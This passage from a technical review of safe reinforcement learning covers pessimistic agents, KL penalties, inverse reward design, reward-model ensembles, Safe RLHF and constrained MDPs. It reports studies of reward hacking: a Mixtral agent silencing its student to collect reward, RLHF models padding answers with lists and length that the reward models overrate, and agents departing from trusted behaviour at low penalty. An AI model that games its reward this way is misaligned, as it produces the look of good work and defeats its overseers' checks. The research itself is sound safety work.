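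Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues also measure success more strictly than Cohen and Hutter, who compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current state. By Cohen and Hutter's standard, an agent that has already entered Hell does as well as the mentor, since nobody can do better from there. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues instead start the mentor and the agent in the same state and let each follow its own path, so an early disaster counts in full. The drawback is again slow learning in high dimensions, with total regret growing roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

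An earlier help-seeking agent, which Kosoy described in 2019, can do better than a mediocre mentor. It approaches the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. However, Kosoy's proof assumes finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the world.

All of these agents have to recognise when they need help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent can learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked only after the agent had made mistakes. Their further analysis suggests that the network did not represent the coin at all. If so, a distance computed from such a network would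 be small between two scenes that differed only in the coin's position, and an agent relying on that distance would not ask for help.

### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Developers who have no mentor on call can record trusted behaviour, train a model to imitate it, and penalise the agent for departing from the imitator. According to Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, all the leading language models of the time used reinforcement learning with a penalty of this kind. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of

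log(agent's probability of an action / imitator's probability of it)

over the actions that the agent takes. If the imitator gives an action a probability of 1 in 22,000, an agent that always takes it pays about 10 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the imitator gives it a probability of zero, the cost is infinite.

This would work well if the imitator were the trusted policy. But training only ensures that the imitator gives reasonable probability to what the trusted person does, so it may also give some probability to things the person would never do. Suppose a pilot never flies into restricted airspace, and the imitator gives a 1% probability to doing so. The imitator still predicts the pilot very well. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, yet it flies into restricted airspace 1% of the time, and its divergence from the pilot is infinite.

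Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is worst in new situations when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor that favours simple programs. One hypothesis is that the pilot behaves normally until some unprecedented event E and then pursues the agent's reward by any means. No recording made before E can refute it. If describing the switch adds 20 bits to the program, this hypothesis has about a millionth of the probability of the normal one. Once E happens, the agent can behave this way for the rest of its life while diverging from the imitator by at most about 20 bits in total.

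The argument has the same structure as the safety proof for the pessimistic agent. In both cases, a hypothesis about what follows an unprecedented event E cannot be ruled out because no data contradict it. The pessimistic agent avoids E because one such hypothesis predicts disaster. An agent kept close to the imitator has more freedom after E, because averaging over hypotheses leaves some probability for almost any simple behaviour, and the agent can choose whichever has the highest reward.

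More recordings help very little. As they accumulate, the simplest unprecedented events occur, so the simplest one remaining takes longer to describe, but the length of its description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Limiting total variation distance, another measure of departure, works even less well. Under such a limit, the only actions whose probability rises are those that maximise the reward, even if the imitator is perfect.

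Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in a real language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation with another copy of the model, which played the student. The agent earned reward when a second program rated the student's replies as positive, and it had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. It learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a steady 0.5. It used much of its budget early to establish the silence, and then needed almost none to continue it. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who behaves this way, so a divergence of 10 nats from the model probably means a larger divergence from the people it imitates.

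GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and rated the original model's teacher above the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of them, and above the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. The agents' teachers were no less silent in longer conversations, although the divergence from the original model per word fell. This matters because developers often set the penalty per word, and a small divergence per word can still allow a complete change of behaviour over a long conversation.

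The experiment does not confirm the whole theory. In the proof, behaviour is simple because it maximises reward, whereas silence was rewarding but simple for other reasons. The researchers also say that their systems were too weak to show the failure in full. Their result is evidence that an agent can turn a predictive model towards simple, inhuman behaviour with little penalty, but not evidence that the outcome would be catastrophic.

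Their remedy again uses pessimism and a mentor. Its imitator, which comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, keeps a set of plausible models of the mentor and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. Suppose one model predicts that the pilot will turn left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, and another predicts the reverse. The imitator then takes each action with probability 0.4 and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

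With a suitable threshold, the true model of the pilot stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. If it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the pilot would. An agent that stays within a KL budget of the imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the pilot. It cannot take an action that the pilot would never take, because the imitator gives that action zero probability. The cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so the number of questions in t steps is at most a constant times t^(2/3).

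This imitator is also intractable. Cohen and colleagues consider using an ensemble instead of the full set of models, but are reluctant to recommend it where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. That argument would be hard to make, because the members of an ensemble can make the same mistake.

### What caution costs

A robust planner that avoids the gap because the crash risk might be 10% collects no new data there, so its range of risk estimates never narrows. If the true risk is 5%, the planner gives up about 6.5 points per delivery indefinitely. That may be worthwhile, since it also avoids the crashes.

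Cohen and Hutter cite early experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which planning for the worst possible outcome at every step did more harm than good. The robust methods of 2005 and the pessimistic agent are milder because they consider only models within some tolerance or above some level of belief.

Some loss is unavoidable in a world with traps. Cohen and Hutter showed in other work that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every environment cannot be safe, because it has to keep trying things. They settle for matching the mentor and argue informally that a pessimistic agent would often do better than a human. They suggest that people very often miss patterns that are 99% certain given what they have seen, and that an agent with β = 0.99 could exploit them. That argument is weaker at the levels of β that the safety theorem may require. If 1 − β is 10⁻⁸, the agent can rely only on patterns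 that are almost beyond doubt.

Much of the burden also shifts to the mentor. An agent that finds a possible disaster in every action has Y = 0 and hands over every time, so its safety depends entirely on the mentor. The proofs assume that the mentor can respond before the agent has to act. A surgeon beside an operating table may be able to do that, but a drone pilot who needs two seconds to take over cannot respond in time when a gust is already pushing the drone towards a wall.

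## Uncertainty about the reward itself

The planners described so far treat their reward as correct and account for uncertainty only in their model of the world. This offers little protection when the reward leaves something out, as the drone's reward leaves out crashes. An agent can also account for uncertainty in the reward by treating it as incomplete evidence of what the designers want.

### Inverse reward design

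*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she rewards it for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. Her reward contains no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight into the lava it meets on the way.

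Alice chose reward values that produced good behaviour in the places she had in mind, so her reward is good evidence about dirt and grass but no evidence about lava. Those places had no lava, so any value for it would have produced the same behaviour.

To make this precise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the reward for a route is a weighted sum w·φ. Here φ might count the cells of each terrain on the route, and w gives the points for each. If Alice means w* but writes w̃, the probability of her writing it is

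P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

where φ̃ is the average of φ when a robot follows w̃ in the training environment, and β measures how good a designer the robot assumes Alice to be. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for every candidate w*. With no lava in training, the lava count in φ̃ is zero whatever Alice writes. The lava weight drops out of the formula, and the robot stays as unsure about it as it was before.

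Suppose the gold is worth 20 points, each dirt cell costs 1, and the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. A straight route crosses two dirt cells and two lava cells, while a detour crosses eight dirt cells:

| Points per lava cell | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −2 | 12 |
| 0 | 18 | 12 |
| +10 | 38 | 12 |
| Average | 18 | 12 |
| Worst case | −2 | 12 |

A robot that maximises average reward over its beliefs drives into the lava, just as it would if the reward were known. Uncertainty about the reward changes its behaviour only if the planner is also averse to risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample many reward weights from the robot's beliefs and choose the route whose lowest reward across the samples is highest, which in this example is the detour.

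The worst-case reward depends on which features are set to zero. If an engineer describes one of two actions with features that are all zero, its reward is zero under every candidate set of weights, and the planner picks it unless the other action is better under all of them. Describing the other action with zeros would reverse the bias. The researchers therefore measured rewards relative to a reference point, and the average features from training worked best. Taking the worst weights separately at each step also helped. The robot then avoids a terrain if any sampled set of weights makes it bad, whereas with a worst case over the whole route, it avoids every dangerous terrain only if a single sample makes them all bad.

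"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The tests compared how often a robot using the method entered lava with how often a robot that took the reward literally did. The method reliably avoided lava when the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. It also helped when lava looked like the target to one of two sensors and like grass to the other.

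In a harder version, the robot saw each cell only as 50 numbers, none of which marked lava. When Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers, the robot still largely avoided the lava. When a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse, because the classifier sometimes labelled a lava cell as the target.

The method does not bound the probability of entering lava. It depends on some candidate reward penalising lava, which a linear reward may be unable to do if the features are poorly chosen. The robot would also avoid good but unfamiliar terrain, such as a second pot of gold. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving this, much as the pessimistic agent asks its mentor.

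Inverse reward design also doesn't help with mistakes about situations the designers did consider. Suppose the drone's designers tested it in a city with the gap, and it flew through. If they had meant to subtract 100 points per crash, the gap would have scored about 3.25 points less than the detour under their intended reward. With β = 1, they would have been about 26 times as likely to write a reward that leads to the detour as one that leads through the gap. The drone therefore infers that they probably don't mind the crashes. This inference is reasonable if they checked its behaviour and were satisfied, but not if they never counted the crashes.

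### When the reward is a learned model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer. Developers of language models therefore often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to score responses so that

P(people prefer A to B) = L(score of A − score of B)

where L is the logistic function. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, usually with a KL penalty for departing from the original model.

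The reward model learns only from the responses that people compared, and as training continues, the language model's responses become less like those. Some of the new responses score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which the true reward falls as the learned reward rises. MOPO and MOReL address the same problem, but with errors in the model of the world instead of the reward.

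Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model instead of human raters to label the comparisons that smaller proxy models were trained on. As the language model moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell, while the proxy score usually kept rising.

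### Penalising disagreement between reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, replaced the single reward model with an ensemble of five. They tested two cautious ways to combine the five scores:

- take the minimum
- take the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

The variance rule has the same form as MOPO's penalty. With λ = 0.5, the rules might treat three answers as follows:

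| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.9, 2, 2, 2, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Bad, overrated by four models | −1, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Both cautious rules rank the good answer above the one that four models overrate, but the plain mean does not. No rule helps with the last answer, because nothing in its scores indicates an error.

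Coste and colleagues used Gao's set-up with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels, since human raters often disagree at about that rate. When they generated as many as 12,500 responses and kept the one with the highest score, neither cautious rule showed any over-optimisation, but the plain mean did when labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by 70 to 75% with noisy ones.

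When the language model was trained with PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated the rest with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which substantially lowered the final score. With noisy labels, the ensemble's variance grew about 2.5 times during training under the plain mean but, as intended, only by about 20% under the variance penalty.

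Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. Coste's five reward models started from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times. They then compared ensembles built from a single pretrained network with ensembles built from different ones. They used human preference data for two of their three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. The third task was writing factually consistent news summaries.

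They also had to set a zero point for the scores, because comparisons determine only the differences between them. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how well it fits the comparisons, so taking the minimum across models would mostly select the model with the lowest constant. They avoided this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a compared pair close to zero.

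The reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data but often disagreed about new responses, particularly if their pretraining differed. With the largest of them choosing the best of several Reddit summaries, a bigger reward model preferred the result to the original model's summary at these rates:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
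| Ensemble with separate pretraining | 90% |

These figures are for the plain mean, which was usually the best rule or close to it. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance, and found that most rules performed similarly. Taking the minimum was worse overall, although the cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with small models on the Reddit task. Much of the benefit therefore came from averaging diverse models, not from penalising their disagreement.

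Even ensembles whose reward models were pretrained separately shared errors. The assistant learned to write lists in about half of its responses, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Models rewarded for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble favoured these changes, so disagreement between them did not reveal the errors. The researchers explain that reinforcement learning can push responses far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

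The two studies differ partly because they define the correct reward differently. In Coste's test, the gold model is right by definition, so the test measures only how well the proxies match it. If the gold model scored lists too highly, more lists would count as an improvement. Similarly, Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when the judge was a language model that had not seen the preference data than when it was the reward model trained on that data.

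### Newer pessimistic reward models

More recent methods try to make reward models cautious without relying on disagreement. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train one reward model against its own favourites:

1. Generate 64 responses to a prompt and find the one that the reward model scores highest.
2. Lower its score relative to a reference response.
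3. Keep the reward model accurate on the human comparisons at the same time.

An inflated score that the comparisons don't support falls, while a high score that they do support is costly to lower. Xu and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with models of one billion parameters. Another language model judged how often each summary beat one written by a person:

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
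|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Pessimism prevented the collapse that usually follows when developers remove the KL penalty. But the best result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary method with its penalty, so the experiment is better evidence that pessimism can replace the penalty than that it works better. The successful model also reached a KL divergence of 114, compared with 9.2 for the ordinary method, which leaves only the reward model to keep its behaviour acceptable.

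Xu and colleagues prove that choosing the best of n responses by their pessimistic reward does about as well as choosing by any other reward, provided the human comparisons cover the responses that the other reward would select. They also assume that the network can represent the true reward. Like MOReL's guarantee, theirs weakens when the data have poor coverage.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalises responses whose internal features are far from those typical of the model after supervised fine-tuning, the stage before reinforcement learning. This can work even where every reward model agrees, but, as with the coin in CoinRun, it can miss differences that the network doesn't represent.

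Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the ensemble rules are all versions of one formula. An adversary may shift the distribution of possible rewards downwards but pays a cost, β times the KL divergence, for doing so. The resulting worst-case score is

−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

where r is the uncertain reward. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. If r follows a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is Coste's rule with λ = 1/(2β).

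For the answer with scores of −1, 4, 4, 4 and 4, the exact formula gives 2.78 at β = 10 and the variance rule gives 2.80. At β = 0.25, they give −0.60 and −5.00, so the variance rule can be much more pessimistic than taking the minimum score, which is −1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, although they point out that a variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71%. They add that the penalty is useful only if the uncertainty is calibrated, and they report no experiments.

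*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the reward in GRPO, a training algorithm that samples a group of responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In one of the paper's examples, a padded answer gets an unreliable score of 20 and raises the average to 9. A good answer with a score of 8 is then below average, so training discourages it.

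Their reward model predicts both a score and a range for each response's reward, and training gives less weight to responses with a wide range. They report better calibration and less reward hacking than standard GRPO on three datasets. The coverage guarantee for these ranges again assumes exchangeability, so it is weakest for the unfamiliar responses that lead to over-optimisation.

### A separate model of harm

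All these penalties protect against errors in the reward, but a response can be dangerous even when its high score is accurate, as with clear instructions for a crime. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset of human judgements about language models' responses, reports that a reward model's helpfulness scores did not correlate significantly with whether people considered a response safe.

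*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore states an explicit constraint. Annotators rank each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and label a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and a separate cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model scores harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below zero.

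Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues say that this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they bound the average:

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] + d ≤ 0

where d sets how strict the bound is. They enforce it with the Lagrangian method, which raises the weight on cost while the model breaks the limit and lowers it afterwards.

The researchers applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. The share of its responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. Not all of this improvement comes from the constraint, because from the second round the researchers also searched for prompts that provoked harmful answers and added them to the training data. A comparison with fixed weights on cost is better evidence for the method. None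 of the seven fixed weights they tried balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable weight did.

Because the bound applies to the average cost, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If 90 responses have a cost of −2 and ten have a cost of +10, the average is −0.8, which meets the limit with d = 0 although one response in ten is harmful. The average also covers only the prompts used in training, and users may ask other things. The cost model is also learned, so training can exploit it. In the second and third rounds, it misclassified the safety of about 15% of test responses.

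Later work changes the constraint or how the system meets it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model satisfies its constraint, and aims to provide one that holds with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates a response. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF training to models that also take images as input. A guarantee about the cost model's scores limits actual harm only to the extent that those scores are right.

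An uncertainty penalty and a harm model therefore miss different things:

| Response | Disagreement penalty on the reward | Separate harm model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear instructions for a crime | No effect if the reward models agree that it is helpful | High cost |
| Harmless nonsense that some reward models overrate | Lower score | No effect |
| Padded list that all the reward models overrate | No effect | No effect |
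| Harm of a kind missing from the training data | Lower score only if the reward models disagree | Possibly a low cost |

Developers could combine the two by training several cost models and using the highest cost any of them predicts. This would make the constraint stricter for unfamiliar responses, but cost models trained on the same labels could share errors, as Eisenstein's reward models did.

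## Constrained decision processes and penalties that can replace them

Safe RLHF limits a language model's average cost, a measure of harm, by adjusting the weight on that cost during training. This is a standard method for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), which Eitan Altman analysed in a 1999 book. For some CMDPs, subtracting a large enough penalty from the reward produces the same behaviour, and several theorems give a sufficient penalty size.

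### The constrained problem

A CMDP adds to an ordinary decision process a cost c(s, a) for each state and action, and a limit d. The task is to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

A constrained decision process can have several costs, each with its own limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) calls a policy feasible if it meets all the limits, and assumes that at least one such policy exists.

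Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and the delivery company sets the limit d at 0.05. The gap route has an expected return of about 82.5 and a crash rate of 9.75%, while the detour returns 76 with no crashes. A drone that always flies the same route has to take the detour, but a policy may also choose between the routes at random. If the drone flies through the gap on 51% of its trips, the crash rate is 5% and the expected return is about 79.4, the highest possible within the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues associate random policies with problems that have several limits, but here the best policy is random with only one.

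If engineers know the transition probabilities and there are few enough states, they can find the exact solution by linear programming. The unknowns are x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The return is then Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) and the cost is Σ x(s, a) c(s, a), so both are linear in the unknowns. A further equation for each state keeps the numbers consistent, because the agent can act in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there:

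Σ x(s, a) over a = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) over s′ and a′

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s. Once the program is solved, the policy takes each action in proportion to its x.

### Adjusting the price of cost

A learning agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, and a robot with a camera has far too many states for a linear program. Most algorithms therefore use the Lagrangian method, which replaces the constrained problem with

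return − λ × (cost − d)

where λ is a number that the algorithm adjusts as it goes along:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost.
2. Improve the policy, using r − λc as the reward.
3. Add α × (average cost − d) to λ, without letting λ fall below zero.
4. Return to step 1.

The step size α sets how quickly λ changes. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as a price. It rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it.

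Suppose λ starts at zero, α is 100, and the drone always finds the best route for the current λ. It first flies through the gap, where the cost exceeds the limit by 0.0475, so λ rises by 4.75 per round. The gap remains the better route until λ passes 67, so the drone breaks the limit in each of the first 15 rounds. In round 16, λ is 71.25 and the drone takes the detour. Its cost is zero, so λ falls by 5 and the drone goes back to the gap. It then keeps switching between the two routes. Its crash rate averages 5% over many rounds, but in any one round it is either 9.75% or zero.

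Real algorithms change the policy gradually, which reduces these swings but doesn't remove them. A variant called PID Lagrangian makes training steadier by also taking into account how large the current excess is and how fast it is changing. It is one of the four algorithms that Mani and colleagues combined with SHAPO.

If training found the exact solution, the policy's average cost would stay within the limit. But the formulation does not bound the cost of a single run or limit the policies that the agent tries before training ends.

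### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in 2017 to keep the intermediate policies close to the limit as well. CPO is a constrained version of TRPO, which changes the policy by a small amount at each update. Let x be the change in the policy's parameters, g the gradient of the return, b the gradient of the cost, and F the Fisher information matrix. At each update, CPO solves

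maximise gᵀx subject to (current cost − d) + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀFx ≤ δ

The first condition keeps the estimated cost of the new policy within the limit. The second keeps the new policy close enough to the old one for the estimates to be roughly right. If no change satisfies both conditions, CPO takes a step that only reduces cost.

CPO guarantees that each new policy nearly satisfies the limit, provided that the old one did and the estimates are accurate. In practice, it estimates g, b and the current cost from a limited number of episodes, and the linear approximation is valid only for small changes.

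### How the algorithms scored in Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) tested these methods on Safety Gym, a benchmark built for the purpose. A simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. The benchmark has 18 tasks with hazards, and the layout changes at random in every episode. Each step with an unsafe contact incurs a cost of 1.

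Users of the benchmark choose the cost limit themselves. Ray and colleagues set it at 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so a robot meets the limit even if it spends 2.5% of its time in unsafe contact. Over a training run of 10 million steps, an agent that stayed at the limit would accumulate a cost of 250,000. Other researchers have chosen stricter limits, such as the 10 per episode in Mani's tests.

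The results below are averages over the 18 tasks, scaled so that PPO, which ignores cost, scores 1:

| Algorithm | Final return | Final excess over the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit on average but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return but remained well over the limit, contrary to the results in its original paper. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors and infer that these tasks are harder than the earlier ones. Lagrangian methods may correct such errors better because they keep raising λ for as long as the measured cost is too high. CPO calculates its penalty from scratch at every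 update, so if it consistently underestimates cost, it repeats the error each time.

On Doggo, the four-legged robot and the hardest of the robots, PPO-Lagrangian's return was zero and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.05. PPO and TRPO learned to make Doggo run, but only by ignoring the hazards. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and trained each agent three times per task. They warn that better tuning could change the results.

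### The case for a separate limit

Ray and colleagues proposed constraints as the standard way to express safety, and raised two objections to putting a fixed penalty in the reward instead. First, designers cannot tell in advance what penalty size corresponds to the safety they want. If it is too small, the agent behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does not ensure that the agent is safe during training, even if the final policy is safe.

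Ray and colleagues argue that constraints solve both problems. The first argument is strong for the kind of limit used in Safety Gym, since designers can specify a cost of 25 per episode without knowing which λ produces it. The second is weaker, because the Lagrangian agents still incurred about a quarter of PPO's cost during training. Ray and colleagues also say that ordinary model-free methods without a memory of past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them.

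Ray and colleagues also argue that constraints suit the way people specify safety. Reducing cost below a certain point usually has no practical value, and a limit expresses this naturally. A rule such as "do not hit a person" also carries over to a new task, whereas a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another. Critics reply that designers can get the cost function wrong just as they can the reward, so constraints only move the problem. Ray and colleagues answer that developers can learn cost functions from human feedback too, as Safe RLHF later did.

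### From the average to every run

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that a limit on average cost treats rare but severe events the same as frequent mild ones, which can encourage risky behaviour. They propose also measuring the expected length of the longest run of consecutive costly steps, because a robot that touches a hazard and leaves at once differs from one that stays there.

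Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the constraint itself so that the limit applies to every run. The agent's state includes its remaining budget z, which starts at d and changes after every step:

z ← (z − c)/γ

After t steps, z equals the cost limit d minus the discounted cost so far, all divided by γᵗ. It is negative exactly when the run has exceeded the limit. The agent receives the normal reward while z is at least zero, and a large negative reward −n at every step after that.

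The agent needs to observe z because the right action in a given place can depend on what has already happened. Suppose the drone may cross at most five cells of the schoolyard per flight, with γ = 1. If it has crossed two, it can cut across a corner of three cells, but if it has crossed four, it has to go round. A policy that depends only on the drone's position cannot distinguish these cases.

As n grows without bound, the optimal policy stays within the budget with probability 1, if any policy can. With a finite n, the agent may still accept a small chance of exceeding the budget if the reward is high enough. It also has to exceed the budget during training to learn to avoid doing so.

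### Newer constrained methods

To make constrained training more stable, *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) makes the policy a little safer at each update instead of forcing it to satisfy the limit at once. It first computes improved action probabilities without a neural network, then trains the network to imitate them. The first step provably moves towards the set of policies that satisfy the limit. Mattick and colleagues report that this helps most early in training, before the agent has learned where the boundaries are, and that even their simplest version matches or beats carefully tuned constrained algorithms.

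For agents that learn from recorded data, *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the constrained problem as a game. An offline learning algorithm looks for the best policy under the current penalty on cost, and a second algorithm adjusts the penalty. The resulting policy is provably close to optimal if both algorithms perform well, and the practical version reliably met its cost limits on the DSRL benchmark.

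Online training remains difficult. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) observe in *Safe-support Q-learning* that most methods based on constraints or penalties still allow the agent to explore unsafe states. Their alternative learns only from a policy that never leaves a safe set, which someone has to supply.

### When a penalty is enough

Sauté RL enforces its limit through a penalty in the reward. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) studied when such a penalty can replace a constraint entirely. They consider deterministic systems, where an action always has the same result, and constraints that forbid failure altogether. The agent starts in a viable state, one from which some controller can avoid failure forever, and receives a penalty p if it fails.

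Their theorem assumes that once failure has become inevitable, it happens within some fixed time T. There is then a finite threshold p* such that for every p above it, all optimal controllers of the penalised problem are safe and also optimal for the constrained problem. In discrete time, a sufficient threshold is

p* = [R₁(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R₂ − R₃)/γ − V] / γᵀ

R₁ is the highest reward available in any state that isn't viable, and R₂ is the highest reward for an action that leads to such a state. R₃ is the lowest reward for an action that leads to a viable state, and V is the lowest value of any viable state under the constraint. The formula compares the most an agent could gain before failing with the least it could get by staying safe. It must divide by γᵀ because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives T steps later.

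Raising p further above the threshold p* doesn't change the agent's best behaviour in viable states, because an agent that never fails never incurs the penalty. Designers can therefore use any penalty they know is larger than p*, without knowing p* exactly.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 unit of reward per second on the shelf until it reaches the far end, but gains 1 unit per second while falling off the near end. In this example, it starts at the near edge, five seconds from the far end, and a fall takes one second. Discounting reduces the weight of a reward to 37% after one second. Driving to the far end is then worth about −0.99, and falling is worth about 0.63 − 0.37p, where p is the penalty, so the robot stays on the shelf if p exceeds 4.4. If the fall took five seconds, the penalty would have to exceed 295.

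It is therefore better to penalise the first event in a chain that leads to failure. A penalty for leaving the shelf can be much smaller than one for hitting the floor. The penalty needed also depends on the ordinary reward. In a simulation of a satellite, any positive penalty was enough when the only reward was for reaching the target orbit. When the reward was instead for being near the right distance from the planet, regardless of speed, the satellite needed a penalty of 111 to be safe everywhere. With deductions for high speed and thruster use, it needed at least 136.

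The theorem allows any large penalty, but Massiani and colleagues note that a huge one can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. Their proof also assumes exact values for every state. They leave open whether a finite penalty is always enough for neural networks, because a network that learns a very low value for an unsafe state may also lower its estimates for nearby safe states.

They also cite Safety Gym, where Lagrangian methods did better than CPO, as evidence that penalties can work well. However, a Lagrangian algorithm adjusts its penalty based on a stated limit, so this result doesn't show that a fixed penalty would have done equally well.

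### How large the penalty has to be

Thomas and colleagues derive a simpler formula for the same kind of problem. Once the agent reaches an unsafe state, it stays there and receives −C at every later step. Suppose every reward lies between r_min and r_max, and failure follows within H steps of any action that makes it inevitable. The derivation compares two cases:

1. An unsafe action can earn at most r_max for H steps and then −C forever. Its value is at most [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ).
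2. A safe action allows the agent to avoid failure forever, earning at least r_min at every step. Its value is at least r_min/(1 − γ).
3. The safe action is certain to be better if the first value is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the sufficient cost is:

| Steps until failure, H | C, paid at every step | Equivalent single payment on failing |
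|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 |

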